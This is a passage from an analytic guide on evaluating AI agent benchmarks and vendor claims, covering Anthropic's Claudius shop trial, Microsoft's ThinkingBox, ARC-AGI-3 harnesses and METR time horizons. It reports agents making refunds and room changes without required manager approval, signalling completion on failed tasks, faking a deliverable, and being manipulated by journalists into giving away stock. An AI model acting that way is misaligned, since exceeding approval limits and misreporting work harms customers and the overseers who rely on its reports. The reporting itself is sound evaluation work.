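These rules left only 43 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the final set covers 23. An agent that scored 100% could still be worse than people at everything on the list. Brand and Burnham (2026) reached a similar view in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, which reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect scores on all three to rise as agents become more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

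In all of these tests, the agent's owner loses nothing if the result is bad. No client demands a refund, and no customer tries to talk the agent into a discount. Each task also starts afresh, so a mistake in one task can't cause trouble in a later one.

### The shop run by Claude

One long-running trial does include customers, money and consequences. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

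Anthropic had Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, manage a vending business in its office for about a month, and the business lost money. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items. But it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, including a staff discount that made little sense because nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When one customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. In its June 2025 report on the trial, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

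Avoiding these mistakes would have taken little skill. A model that could write a competent pricing report in a benchmark still agreed to sell at a loss when a friendly customer asked. This may be partly because developers train such models to be helpful, while a shopkeeper has to refuse some requests.

Anthropic described the next phase in December 2025. The shop had moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had expanded to New York and London. The agent now had software to track customers, stock and the price it had paid for each item, and procedures that made it check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The shop rarely had a week with a loss anymore. Andon Labs also added a second agent as chief executive to keep discipline, but Anthropic doubted that it had helped much. The models changed along with the tools and procedures, so the trial can't show how much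 each contributed to the improvement.

The shop also remained easy to manipulate. The Wall Street Journal installed a version in its newsroom late in 2025, and reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Most customers don't try to break a shop as these journalists did, but a company that puts an agent in charge of refunds will meet a few who do, and those who succeed will tell others how they did it.

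In April 2026 Andon Labs took on a three-year lease for a full-sized shop in San Francisco and put another Claude-based agent, Luna, in charge of managing it, including hiring human staff. The accounts can show whether the shop makes money, but there is no identical shop with a human manager to compare it with, so a loss could be due to the agent, the location or the rent.

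## Checking the test itself

Tests on real work avoid many of the problems with company figures, but their scores can still be misleading. For example, the grader may accept bad work, or the testers may run an agent only once when customers will rely on it thousands of times. Readers can check for most of these faults using the tester's published methods and some arithmetic.

### Automated graders

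Grading the Remote Labor Index is slow because people have to inspect every result. The Center for AI Safety tried using an automated judge instead, an agent that opened the AI's version and the professional's and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The testers tuned it on four older models, setting a single threshold so that it accepted about 3% of their work, as people had. Then they tried it on two models that it hadn't seen:

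| Model | Human acceptance rate | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (about 43) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (about 45) |

If the human verdicts are right, at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted were unusable.

For example, a judge has to open the 3D model to catch GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture. Agents are still poor at operating 3D software, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults as the AI that made them. The older models' failures were often obvious, such as an 8-second video, which is probably why the judge agreed with people when judging those models.

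The judge did rank the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). A developer could use it to check whether a new version is better than the last. It is less reliable for measuring how much better. People accepted a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted only about 5% more.

Automated grading is easier when the grader has a correct answer to compare with. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to grade short answers against a reference. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly right. It didn't review the answers marked right, so the check doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

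The reference answers can also be wrong. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of questions that people found easy, but discarded 115 after an audit found faults such as ambiguous wording or an incorrect answer. *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Makeshift, 2026) describes a Microsoft audit that flagged 22 flawed tasks in two benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. The number of tasks a tester discarded is therefore useful to know, because a tester who discarded none may not have looked for flaws.

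### Checking the records an agent leaves

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains why a test needs to check the database as well as the conversation. In its example, a traveller asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty.

An agent can also change a record it should have left alone. In a task from Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller wants to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, a change that requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money and marked the support ticket as solved. A log would show that the tool calls worked and the customer was satisfied.

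Microsoft built the ThinkingBox software to catch both kinds of error. It has 507 tasks set in five invented businesses, including a shop, a travel company and a car insurer. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records. A language model plays the customer and reveals details such as the booking reference only when the agent asks. At the end, the software compares the database with the one a correct solution would leave. The agent can take any route to that result, but it fails if it misses a required change or makes an extra one. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the reply for a specific point, such as a warning that a quiet room wasn't guaranteed.

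The 12 models made 121,680 attempts and failed 79,853 of them. In 67% of those failures, the agent had called a tool that changes records, received no error from its last tool call and ended with a message that signalled completion. About 53,700 failures therefore looked like successes, compared with 41,827 real successes. At least 56% of the attempts that looked finished had failed, even if every real success also looked finished. The share would be lower for the best models, because the 12 included some very weak ones.

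Microsoft also reports that the final database was wrong in 98.95% of failures. This is close to a restatement of the test, since agents fail most tasks by leaving the database wrong. The breakdown is more useful. In 43% of failures the agent made a change nobody had asked for, and in 25% it left out a required one.

A score that measures only whether the software ran, such as Salesforce's dashboard "success rate", can't detect a refund to the wrong customer. A buyer can detect one by sampling finished tasks and looking up each refund or booking in the company's own records. Microsoft's tasks are synthetic, so its failure rates may not match those on live work. A check of this kind also finds only the errors its author thought to specify.

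### Success on every run

Most published scores are averages over single attempts. A company that lets an agent pay refunds unsupervised also needs to know how often it gets the same task right every time. If an agent succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds on all of k attempts is:

P(all k succeed) = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost exactly 100%. A vendor could therefore advertise the same agent at 43%, 90% or 100%.

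Real attempts usually aren't independent, because an agent finds some tasks easy and others impossible. Microsoft ran every task 20 times per model:

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks with at least one success | Tasks with 20 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |

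(The study's paper, by Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gives Kimi-K3 17.6% in the last column. The table uses Microsoft's later count of tasks.)

If Claude Opus 5's attempts had been independent, it would have had a 0.03% chance of passing an average task all 20 times, so we would expect it to do that on fewer than one of the 507 tasks. It actually passed 241 tasks every time, failed 106 every time, and succeeded about 60% of the time on the other 160. A company that can tell these three groups apart can give the first to the agent, keep the second for staff, and have someone check the agent's work on the third.

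GPT-5.4 has almost the same average as Claude Opus 5 but was fully consistent on about half as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, seven points below GPT-5.4, but passed 231 tasks all 20 times. A buyer who compared only the averages of GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra would choose GPT-5.4, the less dependable of the two.

Even 20 successes in a row leave considerable doubt about an agent's reliability. An agent that fails a task 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing it 20 times in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row.

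Consistency is a problem on simple questions too. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. (With independent errors, a 97% score would have fallen to 61%.)

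These were single questions with no tools, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how often agents complete their work. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, so a company whose agent inspects photos of damaged goods should test that task separately.

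ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday office tasks released in November 2026, shows a similar drop for agents. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 75% in one test and 49% when the testers repeated it twice. Its overall score was 62.5%, so it most likely passed 75 tasks at least once in three runs and 49 every time.

### The harness behind the score

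ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the new model at 99.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. Many outlets repeated the comparison, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage left this out. OpenAI did disclose in a footnote that it had run Astra in its own harness.

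*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, confirms the 99.9% score with OpenAI's settings and reports 62.7% with the standard harness. The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's settings also preserve its private reasoning between moves and summarise older parts of a long game instead of deleting them.

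OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that its settings are the realistic ones because ChatGPT and Codex use them. It says that in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every move. Turning on the two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes scores comparable because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It also believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores, clearly labeled.

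Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The score with Codex's settings matters more to someone who will use Astra through Codex. Someone choosing between companies needs scores from either the same harness for every model or each model's own best harness, and the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% meets neither condition. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

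The harness can also affect a score more than the model's reasoning effort does. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings and its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. A buyer should ask which tools, memory settings, retries and spending cap produced a vendor's score, and whether the product comes with the same ones.

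### Margins of error

A score from a limited number of tasks partly reflects which tasks the testers happened to choose. For a success rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index, so its margin is:

1.96 × √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240) ≈ 0.046

That is 4.6 percentage points either way, or about 11% to 20%. A formula that works better for low percentages gives 12% to 21%. Halving the margin would take four times as many projects.

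The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. Opus 4.8 scored 2.1 points higher than GPT-5.5, but the margin of error on that difference is about 4.6 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the order could be due to chance. Fable 5's lead of 7.5 points over Opus 4.8 is larger than its margin of error of 5.8 points.

Adding new tasks shrinks the margin much more than repeating the same ones. Claude Opus 5 made 10,140 attempts on ThinkingBox, but they covered only 507 tasks. Putting the number of attempts into the formula gives a margin of 0.9 points. Li and colleagues calculated the uncertainty across tasks, and their figures give a margin of 3.7 points, about four times as wide. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are therefore tied on average success, even though they differ so much in consistency.

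The margin of error covers only chance, so a larger sample would not correct for the effects of how a test is graded or run. On the Remote Labor Index, replacing human graders with the automated judge raised GPT-5.5's score by almost 12 points. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points.

### Who controlled the test

Calling a test "independent" can hide a lot, because different people may control different parts of it. Five questions bring this out:

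| Question | Typical vendor case study | Alibaba experiment | Remote Labor Index | METR's first developer trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks? | The vendor, by choosing the customer | Alibaba's software; chance decided which workers had the agent | The researchers, from freelancers' past jobs | The developers; chance decided when they could use AI |
| Who ran the agent? | The customer, often with the vendor's help | Alibaba | The testers | The developers |
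| Who graded the results? | The vendor, by its own definition | Customers, through ratings and repeat contacts | Evaluators managed by Scale AI | METR, from the time each task took |
| Who paid? | Usually the vendor | Alibaba supplied the agent and staff; research funding unclear | Unclear | METR paid the developers; METR's own funding unclear |
| Who could block publication? | The vendor | Unclear; one of the five authors works for Alibaba | Unclear | Unclear |

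The vendor controls almost every step of a case study. Alibaba also had a strong interest in the outcome of its own experiment, but it couldn't steer the agent towards its best workers, because they were chosen at random, and the ratings came from customers. The published results include a large fall in ratings, which is mildly reassuring, but the company may have run other trials that it didn't publish.

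The Remote Labor Index has a conflict of interest because Scale AI sells data to the developers whose models it grades. Developers can also contact Scale to have a model evaluated, so a buyer might ask whether developers can withdraw a poor result. ShellBench's conflict is more obvious, because the OpenClaw Foundation tested its own harness along with four others. It reported that the four open-source harnesses, including its own, were slightly more accurate than Anthropic's Claude Code. That may well be true, but a tester without a harness in the comparison should repeat the test.

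A tester can also have more control in one study than in another. METR designed its own developer trials, but Anthropic could redact the evidence behind METR's October 2026 assessment of the company.

### Outside testing and certificates

For most agents, a buyer won't find an outside test to check. Of the 30 prominent agents in the AI Agent Index, 23 have no public information on third-party testing, and 25 have developers who disclose no internal safety results. Developers report capability benchmark results for only nine.

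The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers often publish more about the model than about the agent they have built on it. On ARC-AGI-3, a different harness changed the same model's score by 37 points, so a vendor that quotes a test of the underlying model hasn't shown how its own product performs.

The Index is an incomplete guide to what testing exists. Staufer and colleagues used public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, and ran no tests of their own. Where they recorded "None found", a vendor may still have a private report that it will show to a serious buyer. They also left out agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis.

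Certificates are easier to find, but most cover information security. The Index found that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are more common than safety frameworks written for agents. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, mainly over security, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both are useful to a company about to hand over its customer records, but they don't measure how often an agent makes errors such as refunding the wrong amount. If a vendor offers a certificate specifically for agents, the buyer should ask to see the test results behind it and find out who paid the certifier.

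## Separating realised from projected capability

A vendor can quote a sound test correctly and still make an untested claim by stating a forecast in the present tense. "Our agent handles 70% of support requests" may mean that the agent did so last month across the whole company, or that it handled 70% of refund requests for three weeks and the vendor expects the same rate for other requests.

### Forecasts in the present tense

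Many of these claims come from pilots. Pilots tend to have simple requests, a manager who wants them to succeed and engineers who fix faults the same day, and these conditions are less common in a wider rollout. Presto's figure of 70% of orders entered by people was true only at its few pilot restaurants, so an investor who applied it to the whole chain would have been badly wrong.

Extrapolating from test scores is also risky. The Decoder ran a headline that agents "can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs", but the figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, which leaves out whole types of freelance work. High rankings are no safer to extrapolate from. Two models that lead Epoch AI's general capabilities index are among those Hong found to fall below Epoch's employee standard.

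Savings are often forecasts too, as Klarna's $40 million for 2024 was.

The hardest claims to classify are those about what a system "can" do. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that month that the company had reached the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents did on the company's own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. The rate was 79% for checks on training runs and 25% for complex code that runs finished models.

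The September announcement and the November figures can both be true, because it is accurate to say an agent can do a three-day task even if it completes one only occasionally. A buyer who took "research intern" to mean that the agent usually finishes its assigned tasks would have been relying on a forecast.

One way to check a claim is to rewrite it in the past tense with a date, a place and a count, such as "In October 2026 the agent closed 4,120 of the 9,300 requests that reached our UK support team, and 510 of those customers came back within 30 days." If the vendor can't supply the numbers, the original claim was a projection.

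### What METR's time horizon measures

Vendors and commentators extend one trend more than any other, the growth in METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluator calculates it. METR hires skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. (Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.) It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

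P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^k)

T is the time a person needs to do the task, H is the time horizon, and k is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance of success is 50%, whatever the value of k.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best figure in March 2025 was about one hour. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is an average doubling time of 4.2 months, so growth has probably sped up, though the two figures are hard to compare because the tasks changed.

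If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. No public model has reached that level. A vendor who sells an agent for "projects lasting weeks" based on the trend is selling a capability that may arrive next year.

#### How firm the numbers are

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

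The measurements are weakest for long tasks, because paying experts to do them is expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. It later warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with that set, so it needed harder tasks before it could report a figure like 27 hours.

The same multiple of task length can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part, since Fithian found that the usual relationship between length and difficulty holds fairly well for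 longer tasks.

#### From a time horizon to a claim about deployment

METR's figures show that public models have very quickly become much better at self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. A claim about live work needs several more pieces of evidence.

Time horizons vary with the type of work. In his February experiment at Epoch AI, Anson Ho noted that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. If that ratio still held, a headline figure of 27 hours would correspond to between 16 and 40 minutes of clicking through websites. Work that depends on judgement is different again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

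The agent also needs to be compared with the right person. METR's human testers are skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so an employee who has maintained the same code for five years might finish a "27-hour" task in far less time.

The claim also needs a human review of the results. In METR's review, software maintainers accepted only about half of the patches that passed automated tests. If that were still true, a 50% pass rate would mean that maintainers accepted about 25% of all patches.

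*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between AI capability charts and real work is enormous. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At 80% success, the converted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for matching models. For the best models available on 1 September, he put the converted horizon at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. This implies that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

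The 12-minute figure deserves attention, but the ratio of 133 depends partly on Naam's own extrapolation. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and the horizon at 80% is always shorter, so his 26.7 hours at 80% goes well beyond what METR measured. The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon on real research work is perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours. That difference is still large enough to matter when using the benchmark to plan staffing.

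### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index and found that success was level, or slightly higher, on tasks that take people longer. In the formula above, k is therefore about zero, and the curve has no point at which success falls to 50%. Agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they may finish in minutes a piece of digital art that would take a person hours.

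Fable 5 had only 38 successes across jobs of all lengths, too few to rule out a gentle decline in success rate as jobs get longer. A decline as steep as the one METR found would probably have shown up. A buyer of design or video work therefore can't assume that an agent will manage small jobs before larger ones.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), a much larger study, found a similar pattern in office work. It took more than 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does, keeping only those that involve text and for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. Workers experienced in the job then gave more than 17,000 ratings of AI responses on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the response without edits as "minimally sufficient".

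If tasks of a given length had a 60% success rate, tasks ten times as long had a success rate of about 52%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's earlier data, the rate for the longer tasks would have been about 34%.

On such a flat curve, the time horizon depends almost entirely on the standard, so a vendor could honestly quote very different numbers. For leading models in the third quarter of 2025, the horizon was about a week at 50% success but no more than about five minutes at 80%. Raising the required quality also shortens the horizon. In mid-2024, the 50% horizon was about three hours for minimally sufficient work and nine minutes for work of average quality.

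Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate itself. On tasks of three to four hours, it rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. They project that it will reach 80% to 95% on most text tasks by 2029 if the trend continues. They call this an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow, and the result also depends on the shape of the curve they chose.

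The projection is easy to misread as the share of office work that agents will do. The researchers list three reasons why it isn't:

- Their sample probably contains too many occupations that are easy to survey, and these may also be easier to automate.
- Every prompt included all the information the model needed, which a company might find expensive or even illegal to supply.
- Installing and running a system may cost more than it saves.

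The standard is also low. GPT-5, one of the leading models in that last quarter, completed fewer than 2% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, where the work was harder and the grading stricter.

### Scoring old forecasts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that 2025 "may" see the first AI agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" meant that no outcome could prove him wrong, but both parts can now be checked against what happened. Agents did join the workforce in the sense that companies used them on live work, and Pan and colleagues interviewed teams that were doing so that year. Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives and Chen and Stratton's data on finished software give little evidence of a material change in output, though a few companies may well have changed a great deal.

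In June 2025, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Nobody can score the forecast yet. If companies were cancelling projects at a constant rate that would reach 40% by that date, they would have cancelled about a quarter of all the projects by now, but nobody has published a count. Scoring the forecast would require a list of projects that existed in June 2025 and a rule for what counts as cancelled, since a company might drop one agent to buy a better one. Even if the forecast comes true, it won't show that agents don't work, because nearly 60% of the projects could still be running.

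Forecasts with numbers and dates are more useful. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March, METR, where she now works, had just estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She now thought her forecast was much too low and expected more than 100 hours by December. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast. At the current rate it would reach about 35 hours by New Year, still inside her original range.

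Her first forecast looks better than the correction, though neither can be scored exactly because of the new tasks. The estimate that changed her mind had a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, and that much uncertainty is a good reason not to revise a plan every time a new model appears.

Ho gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of doing each of three of his tasks by the end of 2026, which is now weeks away. Somebody will have to repeat the tasks to score these forecasts. A standard method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where 0 is perfect. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the AI fails and 0.81 if it succeeds. Three tasks are too few to show whether Ho is a good forecaster, but his forecasts can at least be scored, unlike a claim that AI "may" do a task.

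### Measurements that would settle a claim

These measurements would show whether an agent has done what a seller says it does:

| Measurement | How to calculate it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted completions | Agent results accepted without repair, divided by all incoming tasks | Whether the agent does much of the work or only a small, easy part |
| Human minutes per accepted task | Minutes spent on briefing, review, repair and redoing failures, divided by tasks finished to standard | Whether people have swapped doing the work for checking it |
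| Late failures | Accepted tasks that prove wrong within a fixed period, divided by accepted tasks | Errors that the reviewer missed |
| Cost per accepted task | Fees, failed attempts, wages and set-up costs, divided by tasks finished to standard | Whether saving time also saves money |
| Persistence | The figures above, every month for at least six months, with the model and harness recorded | Early enthusiasm, and changes to the product |
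| Counterfactual | The same figures for similar work that chance assigned to the old method | Improvements that would have happened anyway |

Human minutes should include time spent by contractors and the vendor's own staff. The cost figure should include failed attempts, because agents can be expensive to run. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. A company competing to build the next model might find that worthwhile, but few support departments could justify it.

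### When delegation saves time

An agent doesn't have to succeed most of the time to be worth using. Suppose a person needs h minutes to do a task. If the agent tries first, someone spends r minutes reviewing the result and accepts it with probability p. If they reject it, a person does the whole task from scratch. The expected human time is:

r + (1 − p) × h

Delegation saves time when this is less than h, which simplifies to:

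r < p × h

With h = 60 minutes and r = 15 minutes, the agent saves time only if its success rate, p, is above 25%. At p = 0.5, the expected time is 15 + 30 = 45 minutes, a saving of 25%. If people cost $40 an hour and each attempt costs $4, the expected cost falls from $40 to $34, a saving of only 15%.

In the Remote Labor Index, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, trying the agent first would save human time if reviewing its work took less than about 1 hour and 50 minutes. The evaluators usually took about 11 minutes, but they could compare the work with a professional's version, which a client wouldn't have. The client could still lose money, because if every attempt used the full spending cap, each acceptable result would cost more than a professional's average price.

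The rule rests on several assumptions, and real work often breaks them:

- **Every failure needs a full redo.** If the reviewer can repair a bad draft in 20 minutes, the expected time in the first example falls from 45 minutes to 25. If the draft misleads the person who takes over, the time rises.
- **The agent fails on typical tasks.** Suppose half the tasks take 30 minutes and half take 90, and the agent succeeds only on the short ones. The average is still 60 and p is still 0.5, but the expected time is now 15 + 0.5 × 90 = 60 minutes, so delegation saves nothing. The h in the rule should be the human time for the tasks that the agent gets right.
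- **The reviewer catches every error.** If she misses one bad result in ten and each costs five hours to put right later, the expected time rises from 45 minutes to 57.
- **Nobody spends time on instructions or waiting.** Minutes spent writing the brief belong in r, as do any minutes lost while the agent runs.

If a company reviews nothing, r falls to zero, and any agent that ever succeeds will appear to save time. The company instead loses time to late failures, so readers need to consider the two figures together.

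### A test plan for a support or coding agent

A medium-sized company could run the following test in about six months, most of it follow-up.

1. Baseline. Record eight weeks of work before the agent arrives. For support, log staff minutes per request, repeat contacts within 30 days and corrected refunds. For coding, log hours per task, rounds of review and changes that someone later reverted. Write down the agent's model, harness and settings, and ask the vendor not to change them during the test.

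2. Random assignment. For support, assign customers rather than messages, so that anyone who returns stays in the same group. Run the routing software on both groups, to see which requests the agent would have received in each. For coding, have developers list their tasks and estimate the times before a coin flip decides which ones the agent gets. Keep every task in its original group, including escalations and tasks that somebody abandoned. If developers refuse to work without AI, compare two agents on the same task and count active human time, as METR did in its November pilot, though this won't show what either agent adds.

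3. Sample size. To compare two rates, each group needs about 16 × q × (1 − q) / d² cases, where q is the usual rate and d is the smallest difference that matters. Detecting a 5-point change in a 20% repeat-contact rate takes about 1,000 eligible requests per group. Coding times vary more. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and still had a margin of about 18 points either way, so a test with 40 tasks will detect only a huge effect.

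4. Outcomes. Before the test starts, choose one main outcome, preferably human minutes per accepted task, and set the result that would justify buying the agent. Set limits for late failures and repeat contacts as well. Reviewers shouldn't work for the vendor and, where possible, shouldn't know whether a person or the agent did the work.

5. Follow-up. Count repeat contacts for 30 days, and wrong refunds, reverts and bug fixes for 90. If the company then buys the agent, it should keep sending a random 5% of eligible work to staff for at least six months. Without that group, nobody will be able to tell whether a new model has made things better or worse.

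6. Stopping rule. Pause the test at once if the agent leaks customer data, deletes records or makes a payment above a set limit without approval. Schedule one safety check halfway through, and stop if late failures have passed their limit. Don't stop early because the results look good. A team that checks ten times and stops at the first "significant" difference has about a 19% chance of finding one when the agent makes no difference at all, instead of the usual 5%.
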